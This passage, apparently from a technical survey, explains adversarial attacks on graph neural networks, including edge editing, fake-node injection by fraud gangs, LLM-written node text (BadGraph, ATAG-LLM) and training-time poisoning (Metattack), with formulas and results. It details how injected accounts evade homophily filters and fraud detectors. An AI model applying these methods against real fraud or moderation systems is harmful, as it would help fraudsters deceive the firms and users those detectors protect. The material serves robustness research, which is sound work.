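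Indirect attacks were also weaker than direct ones in the experiments. When Nettack acted through five random neighbours of the target, the retrained GCN still classified 67% of the Cora-ML targets correctly, compared with 1% under direct attack. On a network of political blogs, where nodes have many more edges on average, the indirect attack lowered the figure only from 93% to 86%. Indirect attacks also require more information about the graph. A direct attack could do significant damage with information about only the 10% of the graph nearest to the target, whereas an indirect one needed about 75%.

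A payment company that prevented strangers from creating edges to an account would therefore block the most effective attack, but an attacker who hijacked a neighbouring account could still do some damage.

### Learning an attack from the victim's answers

Nettack needs the graph and its labels to train a surrogate model. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack for someone who sees only the victim model's predicted labels. The attack uses a program trained by reinforcement learning.

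The state is the partly altered graph together with the target. An action adds or deletes one edge. After the last permitted change, the attacker queries the victim and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. Earlier changes receive no reward, so the attacker has to learn which of them lead to a wrong prediction at the end. It does this by estimating $Q(s, e)$, the expected final reward for making change $e$ in state $s$ and then making the best remaining changes it can.

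Scoring every pair of nodes would be too slow, so Dai and colleagues split the choice of an edge into two. The program first picks one endpoint $u$ and then the other endpoint $w$, using two functions linked by

$$Q_1(s, u) = \max_w Q_2(s, u, w).$$

On a graph of Cora's size, this requires about 5,400 scores per change instead of 3.7 million. The two functions are GNNs, so the program can apply what it has learned to targets it has never queried.

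For node classification, the attacker could delete only one edge, within two steps of the target. On Cora, the learned attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%, close to the 70.7% reached by trying every permitted deletion. Random deletion lowered it to 78.5%. On a separate set of Cora papers, where the attacker could not query the victim model, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%. The best possible attack would have lowered it to 70.8%, so the learned attack achieved roughly half of the possible drop. On a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, the accuracy of detecting abnormal transactions fell from 88.7% to 85.4%.

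These tests are transductive, so a defender who had kept the clean graph could have ignored the deletions. The attack also needs a query for every trial during training, and a company could limit the number of queries. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a later method, ReWatt, which rewires edges and outperformed the method by Dai and colleagues.

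Dai and colleagues also attacked graph classification. They generated 15,000 random graphs and trained a GNN to tell whether each had one, two or three connected components, meaning separate pieces with no edges between them. A program can compute the right answer for this task, so they could limit the attacker to changes that kept the true count the same, such as adding an edge between two nodes in the same piece.

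On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, the attack lowered the accuracy of a model with three rounds of message passing from 98.2% to 41.9%, but that of a five-round model only from 99.1% to 91.3%. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the five-round model fell from 97.9% to 49.5%. A gradient attack was often weaker, probably because the model sums all the node representations before classifying, which makes the gradients of most edges similar. A GNN can therefore score very well on this task without learning to count components reliably. These results don't measure how easily someone could fool a model that predicts the toxicity of molecules, where an added bond may create a different substance.

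### Turning edges into probabilities

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, found a way to use gradients even though edges are discrete. They give every pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$, where 1 means flipping the edge (adding it if absent, removing it if present) and 0 means leaving it alone. During the search, they let the variable take any value between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability of a flip. An attacker can then improve all the variables at once by projected gradient descent:

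$$s \leftarrow \Pi\big(s - \eta\, \nabla f(s)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the attack loss, for example the sum of the margins over the attacked nodes, and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient step lowers the loss but may exceed the budget. The projection $\Pi$ corrects this by subtracting the same number from every variable and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1, so that they add up to no more than the budget. If three pairs have the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and the budget is one flip, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

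At the end, the attacker has to turn the probabilities back into whole edges. Xu and colleagues draw 20 random graphs from the final probabilities and keep the most damaging one within the budget.

They used this method to attack many nodes at once with a shared budget of 5% of the edges. On Cora, it raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy gradient attack raised it to 25.2%. Randomly deleting edges within classes and adding edges between classes raised it to only 18.9%, so the choice of edges matters much more than their number. They also designed a version that anticipates retraining, which belongs with the poisoning attacks, where gradients have to pass through the training process.

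### PR-BCD, for graphs with millions of nodes

Attacks that use a variable for every pair of nodes need a lot of memory. According to Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, such an attack needs about 20 GB for PubMed, a citation graph with fewer than 20,000 nodes. For their largest graph, with 111 million papers, just storing the full adjacency matrix would take 49 petabytes.

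Nearly all of those variables end up at zero because the budget allows few flips. Geisler and colleagues exploit this in an attack called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD).

1. Draw a random block of $b$ node pairs and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step for these pairs only, then project onto the budget as before.
3. Discard the pairs whose probability is still zero and draw new random pairs to replace them. If fewer than half are at zero, discard the least probable half of the block instead.
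4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs, refine the remaining probabilities, and sample the final edges.

The extra memory depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible edges. The attack skips most node pairs in a large graph, but there are usually many harmful edges, so it can do well without finding the most harmful ones. On small graphs it matched the version that stores every pair.

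Geisler and colleagues also found that earlier attacks on whole graphs often pursued the wrong goal. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log Z_{v,y}$, and it grows fastest when the true class already has a low probability. An attacker who maximises its average therefore spends much of the budget on nodes that the model already gets wrong. They replaced it with

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_{v,c} - z_{v,y}\Big),$$

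where $z$ is the score before the softmax. This function is steepest where the margin is near zero and flat far from it, so the attack concentrates on nodes it can flip cheaply. In a test on PubMed, a related loss that ignores misclassified nodes made accuracy drop twice as much as cross-entropy did. This means that some earlier results underestimated how vulnerable the models were.

On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a neural network that ignores the edges. On the graph of 111 million papers, Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes. They flipped about 90% of an undefended model's predictions with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, and the attack used less than 11 GB of memory.

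Attacks also succeeded much more often on the large graphs than on the small ones. With a budget of a quarter of each target's degree, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 38% of targets in Cora-ML and 92% in arXiv, a graph of 169,000 papers. Results on Cora may therefore overstate the robustness of deployed systems.

PR-BCD is a white-box attack because it needs the victim model's gradients. It is mainly useful to owners who want to test their own model against a strong attacker. The drop in accuracy it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case drop, because a better search might find a graph that reduces accuracy further.

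### Why attacks transfer

An attacker without access to the victim model can compute the changes on a surrogate and hope that they transfer. In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, they usually did. The changes that Nettack found with its linear surrogate lowered the share of correct predictions on Cora-ML from 84% to 17% for a Column Network, another type of GNN, and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk. DeepWalk isn't a GNN and doesn't use features; it learns representations from random walks along the edges. This result suggests that Nettack's edges mislead almost any method that relies on connections, not just the GCN.

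Attacks still lose effectiveness when they transfer from a surrogate model to a different victim. Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD, which uses the victim's own gradients, with SGA, an earlier attack that uses a linear surrogate called SGC. On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, SGA succeeded on 83% of targets when the victim was also an SGC, close to PR-BCD's 91%. Against a GCN, SGA succeeded on 58% and PR-BCD on 92%. A defence tested only against transferred attacks may therefore look stronger than it is.

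Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason for transfer in the case of feature attacks. They drop the ReLU, as Nettack does, and ask which change $\Delta X$ to the feature matrix moves the model's scores the most when the sum of its squared entries can be at most $\gamma$. The answer is a product of two parts:

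$$\Delta X = \sqrt{\gamma}\; u\, w_1^{\top}, \qquad u_i = \frac{\sqrt{d_i + 1}}{\sqrt{\sum_j (d_j + 1)}}.$$

The vector $w_1$ is the combination of features to which the model's weights respond most strongly. The vector $u$ gives the size of the change at each node. It depends only on the node degrees, so it is the same for every model on that graph, and the attack transfers between models to the extent that they share $w_1$. On graphs with continuous features, Mafi and colleagues report that the attack kept 97% to 104% of its effect when applied unchanged to four other architectures. It requires no gradients and was up to 70 times faster than Nettack.

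The formula makes the largest changes at high-degree nodes, whose features reach many other nodes and are therefore useful for disturbing the whole graph. This is consistent with the finding that low-degree nodes are easier to fool, because that finding concerns changing a node's own prediction, which is harder when the node has many connections. The proof concerns how far the scores move rather than how many predictions change. Features that can only be 0 or 1 also require rounding.

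### When nodes carry text

When a node's features come from text, such as a paper's title or a product description, an attacker can rewrite that text. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) divides attacks on such graphs into editing text, editing edges, and injecting new nodes with their own text. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes text edits that range from typing errors to synonyms and paraphrased sentences. In *S-GAP* (2026), an attacker who modifies an existing node may change only that node's text and edges.

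Some of the attacked models are GNNs that receive encoded text. Others are large language models (LLMs) that either receive a written description of the node and its neighbours or combine text with a graph encoder. *TrustGLM* (2025) tested several LLMs with graph encoders and found that those relying more on text were more vulnerable to text attacks, while those relying more on structure were more vulnerable to changed edges.

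*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* describes BadGraph, which uses an LLM as the attacker. It works without access to the victim.

1. A GNN of the attacker's own encodes the graph and lists the nodes least similar to the target.
2. The LLM reads the target's text and its neighbours' texts. It picks the most closely related neighbour, whose edge the attacker deletes, and the least related node on the list, to which the attacker adds an edge.
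3. The LLM extracts a keyword from the new neighbour's text that reflects its category.
4. The LLM rewrites the target's title to include this keyword while keeping some of the original words.

The attack costs about \$0.0009 per node. The table shows accuracy on Cora for two GNNs that use the text encoder SBERT and the language model DeepSeek-V3, which classified papers without training on the graph.

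| Victim | No attack | Text only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.1% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 56.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 86.0% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 25.6% | 67.0% | 17.0% |

The language model depends almost entirely on the text, so changing the graph's edges has little effect on it. For the GCN, the combined attack lowers accuracy by 31 points, nearly twice the sum of the separate attacks, probably because the new title and the new edge both point to the same wrong class. When the text and the edge pointed to different nodes, the GCN's accuracy was 63.9% instead of 56.0%. A defender who tests edges and text separately could therefore greatly underestimate the damage from a combined attack.

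### What "unnoticeable" means on a graph

The evidence that BadGraph is hard to notice is weaker. On the Arxiv dataset, attacking 1,000 nodes cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 64.6% to 22.9%, while the homophily of the graph's edges fell only from 0.8184 to 0.8182. But the attack altered just 0.17% of the edges, so an average over the whole graph would barely change no matter which edges were altered. Homophily also doesn't measure whether the new titles make sense.

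A deeper problem is that the model's new answer may be reasonable. The attacker prompts the LLM to make a paper's title fit another category. If the title now describes a different subject and one of the paper's citations does too, a human reader might also put the paper in that category.

An adversarial example should change a model's prediction without changing the correct answer. People can check this for images by looking. Dai and colleagues could check it in their connected-components task but had no such test for real networks, so they made only small changes near the target and stopped at one deleted edge. Deleting two edges would have lowered accuracy to 60% or less, but might have changed the true class of some nodes.

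In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual limits do not prevent this. The degree test in Nettack is an example. If an attacker replaces the edges $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$, all four nodes keep their degrees, so repeated swaps could rewire the entire graph without changing its degree distribution.

To measure the problem, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with known probabilities for every edge and feature. An edge between two nodes of the same class was about four times as likely as one between classes. From these probabilities, they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack. They call this best possible classifier the reference, and it serves the same purpose as a human viewer does for images. An altered graph counts as adversarial only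 if the model was right before the attack and the attack changes the model's prediction but not the reference's.

They then connected test nodes to nodes of the other class. In one setting, nodes had only about four neighbours on average, and the reference classifier scored 68.4% from features alone and 91.7% with edges. Adding one edge changed the most likely class of 9.1% of nodes, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. When the number of added edges was the node's degree plus two, the budget in Nettack's main experiment, the most likely class changed for 99.4% of nodes.

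If a change to the graph also changes a node's most likely class, a model that keeps its old prediction is wrong, but standard tests count this as robustness. Gosch and colleagues call it over-robustness. In one setting with weakly informative features, it made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a deliberately weak attack, and 11.4% against Nettack. Spreading the known labels along the edges and combining them with the GCN's predictions reduced the 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy.

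This is a serious objection to large budgets, but it doesn't invalidate the attacks. The same budgets also included many truly adversarial graphs, and when the attack was strong, models ranked the same for robustness with or without the correction. The percentages come from synthetic graphs. Nobody knows the probabilities for real networks, so Gosch and colleagues could only conjecture that models trained on Cora-ML are also over-robust.

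"True class" here means the class the reference gives, which is the most likely one given the graph and may differ from the facts. A fraudster who makes payments to ten honest shops is still a fraudster, even if the best possible classifier would now call the account honest. From the company's point of view, the attack has succeeded, but the GNN's design is not to blame, since no classifier could do better with the same graph. The company would have to find out which payments were fake or collect other evidence about the account.

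## Injection attacks, which add new nodes

An attacker can flip the prediction for account $a$ by linking it to an account with feature −2, but this requires some control over one of the two accounts. The attacker can avoid this problem by opening a new account, giving it the feature −2, and sending a small payment to $a$, which has the same effect on the average.

Attackers can inject nodes without access to anyone else's records. For example, a fraudster can post reviews under several names or file extra insurance claims. Some networks still limit which edges the attacker can add. A friendship link usually needs the other person to accept, whereas a payment creates an edge without the recipient's consent. Researchers mostly ignore this difference and let a new node connect to any existing one.

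### The injection problem

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write the altered graph as

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_{\text{new}} \\ A_{\text{new}}^{\top} & O \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The original $A$ and $X$ stay as they were. $A_{\text{new}}$ holds the edges between old and new nodes, $O$ the edges among the new nodes, and $X_{\text{new}}$ the new nodes' features. The attacker chooses all three to do the most damage, subject to

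$$|V_{\text{new}}| \le \Delta, \qquad 1 \le d_u \le b, \qquad \min(X) \le X_{uk} \le \max(X)$$

for every new node $u$ and feature $k$. There can be at most $\Delta$ new nodes with at most $b$ edges each, and their features must stay within the range of the existing ones.

The limit on features can matter as much as the limit on nodes. If no account in the network has a feature below −0.5, one new account can lower the score of $a$ from 0.4 only to 0.1. A second new account lowers it to −0.05, which flips the prediction.

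The attacker also has to decide how many existing nodes to connect each new node to. In a GCN layer, a new node with 20 edges has about 31% as much weight at each target as a new node with one edge, but it may do more damage in total.

### Where to connect, and what features to give

The best features for a new node depend on which nodes it will influence, and the best edges depend on the effect those features can have. Early attacks chose features and edges separately.

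NIPA (2020) uses reinforcement learning to choose edges and labels for the new nodes. According to Chen and colleagues, a fixed rule then generates features to match each label. NIPA is a poisoning attack, so the model's owner trains it on the fake nodes and their labels.

TDGIA (2021) is an evasion attack that uses a surrogate model. It first looks for weak points in the graph's structure and connects the new nodes there, then optimises their features. In a variant by Chen and colleagues, the score of a possible target $u$ is a term based on the surrogate's prediction multiplied by

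$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{b\,d_u}} + \frac{0.1}{d_u}.$$

With $b = 20$, this comes to 0.19 for a node of degree 2 and 0.03 for one of degree 50, so the attack favours low-degree nodes.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HeTa*, reuse TDGIA's smooth loss, which the attacker minimises:

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \max(r + \ln p_v,\, 0)^2.$$

Here $V$ is the set of targets and $p_v$ is the probability of the true class. With $r = 4$, a target's term is zero once $p_v$ falls below about 1.8%, so the attack stops optimizing against it.

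### The case that injection beats editing

Chen and colleagues prove that injecting nodes can do at least as much damage as editing the existing graph, with an equal or smaller budget. The proof assumes a GNN with fixed weights and no activation functions, a graph with no isolated nodes, and budgets that are small relative to the graph. It also assumes that both the injecting attacker and the editing attacker find their best attack.

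The main idea is to substitute an injected node for an added edge. Suppose an editor adds an edge between $u$ and $v$ to change the prediction for $u$. An injector can instead place a new node between them and tune its features until it has the same effect on $u$. The injector can then keep adjusting the features to do more damage, which the editor can't do with an edge to an existing node.

However, the editor's budget limits the number of changed edges and features, while the injector's limits the number of new nodes, each of which comes with several edges and a full set of features. In the experiments on Cora, adding 60 nodes increased the number of nodes by only 2.2% but the number of edges by up to 23.3%. The theorem doesn't show that injection is stronger when both attackers may add the same number of edges.

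### Why injected nodes can be easy to filter

The freedom to choose features has a drawback for the attacker. Chen and colleagues show that as a gradient attack improves the new node's features, their similarity to the target's features keeps falling or at best stays level. They measure the homophily of a node by comparing its features with those of its neighbours:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\; \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big).$$

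This measure needs no labels, unlike the share of same-class edges. A defender can exploit the drop by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. A second theorem states that, if the defender uses a suitable threshold, injection does no more damage than editing.

This theorem needs stronger assumptions. The injection must come from the substitution above, with features optimised by gradient descent on a linear surrogate, and every node's features must identify its class exactly. With three classes, for example, every node of the first class has the features (1, −½, −½).

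Chen and colleagues reward the attacker for making new nodes similar to their neighbours, by subtracting $\lambda$ times the new nodes' average homophily from the loss that the attacker minimises. Suppose a model averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, then scores the node by the first feature minus the second. The target and its one neighbour both have features (1, 0.5), so the target's score is 0.5. A new node with features (−2, 2) would lower this to −1, but its cosine similarity to the target is −0.32, so a filter that deletes edges with similarity at or below zero would remove its edge. A new node with features (0, 2) has a similarity of 0.45 and passes the filter. It lowers the score only to −0.33, but that is enough to flip the prediction.

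### Does the argument hold without homophily?

In the idealised graph of the second theorem, two nodes of different classes have a similarity of $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Because this is always negative, a filter that deletes edges with similarity at or below zero also deletes every legitimate edge between classes. If real features behaved this way, the filter would delete 19% of the edges in Cora and 77% in the heterophilic graph Squirrel. The theorem compares two attacks on a filtered model and does not account for the harm the filter itself does.

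Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on two heterophilic graphs. The table shows the accuracy of the best filtering defence against TDGIA, with and without the homophily constraint. They trained the models without the test nodes and used a surrogate model for the attacks.

| Dataset | Same-class edges | Average feature homophily | Edges added, at most | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with constraint |
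|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.59 | 23.3% | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% |
| arXiv | 0.65 | 0.86 | 10.3% | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Chameleon | 0.26 | 0.62 | 19.1% | 61.9% | 62.0% | 46.4% |
| Squirrel | 0.23 | 0.58 | 2.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% | 31.5% |

The filter stopped most of the damage on all four graphs, but attacks that used the constraint evaded it. Neighbours in Chameleon and Squirrel usually belong to different classes, but their features are about as similar as those of neighbours in Cora. Because the filter compares features and doesn't use labels, these results provide little evidence about graphs whose neighbours have dissimilar features.

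The constraint can also make an attack less effective. On Chameleon, a simpler gradient attack lowered average accuracy across all tested models to 33.2% without the constraint, but only to 38.0% with it. Against every attack on Cora, at least one defence that combined several protective methods kept accuracy above 75%.

### One new node per target

More recent attacks are often limited to one new node with one edge for each target. In *JANUS*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue that preserving homophily is not enough to make a node look genuine. They train a generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for raising the victim model's loss and adding a bonus when the victim's prediction is wrong. They also train it to fool a second network, which learns to distinguish altered graphs from real ones.

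Another term keeps the new node's features $x$ close to those of real, high-degree nodes near the target. Zhang and colleagues present it as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_j \gamma_j \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \gamma_j = 1.$$

With only one new node, the choice that minimizes the term puts all the weight on the nearest $x_j$. Before the smoothing used to compute it, the term is therefore the squared distance from the new node to the most similar sampled node.

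TIRBA, the attack in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, also learns from the victim model's outputs. It finds the target's second most probable class, averages the features of accessible nodes in that class, and steers the new node's features toward this average. It processes features and edges together so that the choice of each can depend on the other. The main tests don't measure whether this improves the choice of edges, because they allow only one edge and always attach it to the target.

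The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified in the two sets of tests, including those it already misclassified before the attack.

| Dataset | JANUS tests: no attack | TDGIA | JANUS | TIRBA tests: no attack | Random node | TDGIA | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.1 | 31.2 | 60.7 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 28.6 | 63.8 |
| Citeseer | 25.1 | 44.2 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 74.0 |
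| Cora-ML | 14.4 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 58.9 |
| PubMed | 21.9 | 70.9 | 89.5 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 70.0 | 88.8 |

Both attacks clearly beat TDGIA, but the set-up has a large effect on error rates. On PubMed, even a random node raised the error rate to 62.8%. On Cora-ML, TDGIA produced an error rate of 68.7% in one study and 25.8% in the other. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues treated the features there as continuous, which gives an attacker more freedom than binary features. In their tests, NIPA barely changed the error rate, which was 19.7% on Cora, but they used it for evasion with a single node, which it wasn't designed for.

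Making the injected nodes realistic strengthened JANUS even against an undefended model, in contrast to Chen and colleagues' results. On Citeseer, the model's error rate was 66.9% with the realism terms and 43.2% with reinforcement learning alone. Perhaps real features guide the search toward useful combinations. Removing TIRBA's class-average guidance also weakened that attack more than removing any other component.

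Zhang and colleagues used a standard outlier detector to look for the new nodes in a graph of Amazon products. Its AUC was 0.90 for TDGIA with the homophily constraint and 0.48, about the same as guessing, for JANUS. A new node can therefore pass a homophily filter and still be easy to find. However, their tests against defences used far larger budgets, adding 1,000 nodes to a Citeseer graph of 3,327, and the graph's owner would probably notice that growth.

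### Nodes with readable text

When a model computes node features from text, an attacker who opens an account can choose the words but can't set the feature vector directly. Most vectors in the permitted range don't correspond to any readable text. The text must also fit the site's length limit and subject, and a moderator can read it. An attack that optimises the vector directly may therefore find one that no acceptable text would produce.

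*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATAG-LLM, a four-step method that uses a language model to write the text itself.

1. Train a surrogate GCN with labels for 10% of the test nodes, and use an explanation tool to find the neighbours that most affect the target's prediction.
2. Ask the language model for texts that differ from the target's. Some prompts also ask it to imitate or combine dissimilar texts from the dataset. All prompts specify the subject and a maximum length.
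3. Keep the text whose encoding is least similar to the target and its important neighbours, with 90% of the weight on the target.
4. Attach a node with this text to the target, and repeat until the budget runs out.

They tested the method on correctly classified nodes in two Amazon datasets, allowing 5, 10 or 20 new nodes with one edge each. On a graph of 8,886 fitness products, with ten new nodes, a GCN misclassified 85.8% of the tested nodes and EGNNGuard, which filters dissimilar neighbours, misclassified 91.5%. The rates were 40.9% and 4.8% for TDGIA, which sets the vectors directly, and 10.4% and 3.2% for WTGIA, an earlier attack that chooses words first and has a language model turn them into text.

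The least similar text gets past a filter that removes dissimilar nodes, probably because any readable text on the right subject is still similar enough to pass, whereas an unrestricted vector may not be.

The advantage was smaller on a graph of 41,551 history books, where the texts can be much longer. Ten nodes misled the GCN on 33.3% of targets, compared with 42.7% for TDGIA and 30.9% for a language model that wrote about the subject without further guidance. Much of the effect on this graph seems to come from adding several plausible books, regardless of their exact wording. When the new nodes could not connect directly to the target, the rate for ten nodes fell to 43.5% on the fitness graph and 20.3% on the book graph.

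### Graphs with several kinds of nodes

A heterogeneous graph has several types of nodes, such as authors, papers and subjects, or several types of edges. An attacker must also choose which type of node to add. Wang and colleagues found that different GNNs depend on the same relations. In ACM, a graph of publications, removing the edges between authors and papers usually reduced the models' performance most.

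The HeTa attack uses a simple surrogate model to learn a weight for each relation. It adds a node to the relation with the largest weight, uses gradients to choose the node's edges, and then reduces that weight so that later nodes can be added to other relations. Each new node's degree can be at most the graph's average.

Adding 1% extra nodes to ACM reduced the accuracy of a model called HAN from 90.5% to 55.8%, and that of another called HGT from 90.8% to 80.1%. Wang and colleagues computed the attack on the surrogate, so these drops show that it transferred to both models, though it harmed HAN much more. HeTa's lead over the three attacks they compared it with is less informative because two of them were designed for graphs with only one type of node.

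### Fraud gangs

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, study fraud gangs that add fake nodes to make a detector classify their existing fraudulent nodes as honest. The datasets cover fake news articles (GossipCop-S), spam reviews (YelpChi) and medical insurance claims (LifeIns, from an unnamed insurer). They form the gangs by grouping fraudulent nodes that share metadata or connections.

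Their attack, MonTi, uses a transformer, a network that can relate all the nodes in a group to one another. MonTi generates the features and edges of all the new nodes together and can give some nodes more edges than others. Each new node must connect to at least one gang member. On the first two datasets, the number of new nodes is about 5% of the gang and its direct neighbours, with a cap for large gangs; on LifeIns, it is 20%.

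The attacker knows the graph and some labels and uses a GCN as the surrogate. The table shows the percentage of fraudulent targets that each model missed before and after the attack. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are fraud detectors designed to catch fraudsters who connect to honest users or imitate them.

| Victim | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.7 → 92.6 | 87.1 → 92.2 | 27.7 → 99.5 |
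| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

The specialised detectors resisted the attacks much better on insurance claims, and GAGA resisted them much better on all three datasets. This suggests that designing a model for heterophily can help it resist injection, but CARE-GNN and PC-GNN failed badly on fake news. On YelpChi, attacks computed with CARE-GNN itself as the surrogate raised its error rate only to 31.9%, while those computed with a GCN surrogate raised it to 55.6%. A detector tested only with attacks computed on the same type of model can therefore look safer than it is.

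Simple attacks also did considerable damage. In fake news detection, giving the new nodes features copied from random real articles raised CARE-GNN's error rate to 78.2%. GAGA's error rate under the same attack was only 25.7%, so carefully designed features mattered much more against GAGA.

Larger gangs did more damage. For gangs whose members and direct neighbours totalled at most ten, the attack raised CARE-GNN's error rate from 48.0% to 58.7%. For those with totals above 1,000, the error rate rose from 55.0% to 98.7%. But larger gangs could also add more nodes, so Choi and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of gang size from that of the budget.

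These tests were transductive, so an insurer could protect its old claims by scoring them on a stored clean graph. It couldn't do this for a fraudulent claim that arrived together with the injected fake claims.

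## Poisoning attacks, which change a graph before training

An insurer that retrains its fraud detector may do so on fake claims already in its records. The fake claims affect the model's weights, so the new detector can make mistakes even on claims unconnected to them.

### A problem with two levels

Poisoning is a two-level problem because the attacker chooses the altered graph, and the owner then trains a model whose weights depend on it. To test a changed edge, a poisoning attacker has to train a new model, while an evasion attacker only has to run the finished model once. Cora has 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so finding the best single edge to change by trial would take about six weeks even if each training run took only a second.

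The attacker can instead calculate how the trained weights respond to a small change in the graph. Take a model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $wh$ for a node with representation $h$. The only training node has label 1, and its representation is 1 on the clean graph. A poisoned edge of weight $a$ lowers this to $h = 1 - a$, where $a = 0$ means no edge and $a = 1$ a full edge. The training loss is $(wh - 1)^2/2$. Training starts at $w = 0$, where the slope of the loss is $-h$, and takes one step of size 0.5. This gives

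$$w = 0.5h = 0.5(1 - a).$$

Now consider a test node elsewhere in the graph, with representation 1 and label 1. Its loss is $(w-1)^2/2$. Without the poisoned edge, $w = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.125. With the full edge, $w = 0$ and the loss is 0.5, although nothing about the test node has changed. At $a = 0$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da} = \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dw}\cdot\frac{dw}{da} = (-0.5)(-0.5) = 0.25.$$

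The derivative is positive, so the attacker should add the edge. An attacker who treated the weight as fixed would set $dw/da$ to zero and conclude that the edge was harmless. Even the correct derivative gives only a rough estimate. Using it, the attacker would expect a full edge to raise the loss by 0.25, but the actual rise is 0.375.

### Targets and materials

A fraudster would usually want a targeted attack on a few chosen nodes, while a saboteur might prefer a global attack, which raises the error rate across the whole test set.

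Nettack, a targeted attack, avoids the two-level problem by choosing its changes on a surrogate with fixed weights. The changes usually still work after retraining, probably because most of them are right next to the target. A global attacker can't make enough changes to reach every neighbourhood, so their effect on the weights matters much more.

Structure poisoning changes a graph's edges, feature poisoning changes its nodes' attributes, and label poisoning changes the answers the model learns from.

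### Metattack: differentiating through training

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first global poisoning attack on node classifiers, now usually called Metattack. The attack treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate, and adjusts it to make the trained model worse. The attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the victim model, so the attack uses a surrogate, again a two-layer GCN without the ReLU.

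1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use it to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Reset the surrogate to random weights and train it on the current graph for $T$ steps (100 in the main experiments), keeping a record of every step.
3. Compute the trained surrogate's loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the guessed labels. Differentiate this loss with respect to every entry of $A$, going back through all the training steps.
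4. Score each pair of nodes by $S(u,v) = \nabla_{A_{uv}}^{\text{meta}} \cdot (1 - 2A_{uv})$. The second factor is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one, because removing an edge lowers its entry.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score that leaves no node isolated and passes Nettack's test on the degree distribution. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The derivative in step 3 is called the meta-gradient. Let $f$ be the surrogate's output, $\theta_t$ its weights after $t$ training steps and $\alpha$ the size of a step. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ for the attacker's loss, which falls as the loss in step 3 rises or is simply that loss, depending on the sign convention, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ for the training loss,

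$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \nabla_f \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} \cdot \big[\nabla_A f_{\theta_T}(A) + \nabla_{\theta_T} f_{\theta_T}(A) \cdot \nabla_A \theta_T\big],$$

$$\nabla_A \theta_{t+1} = \nabla_A \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_A \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

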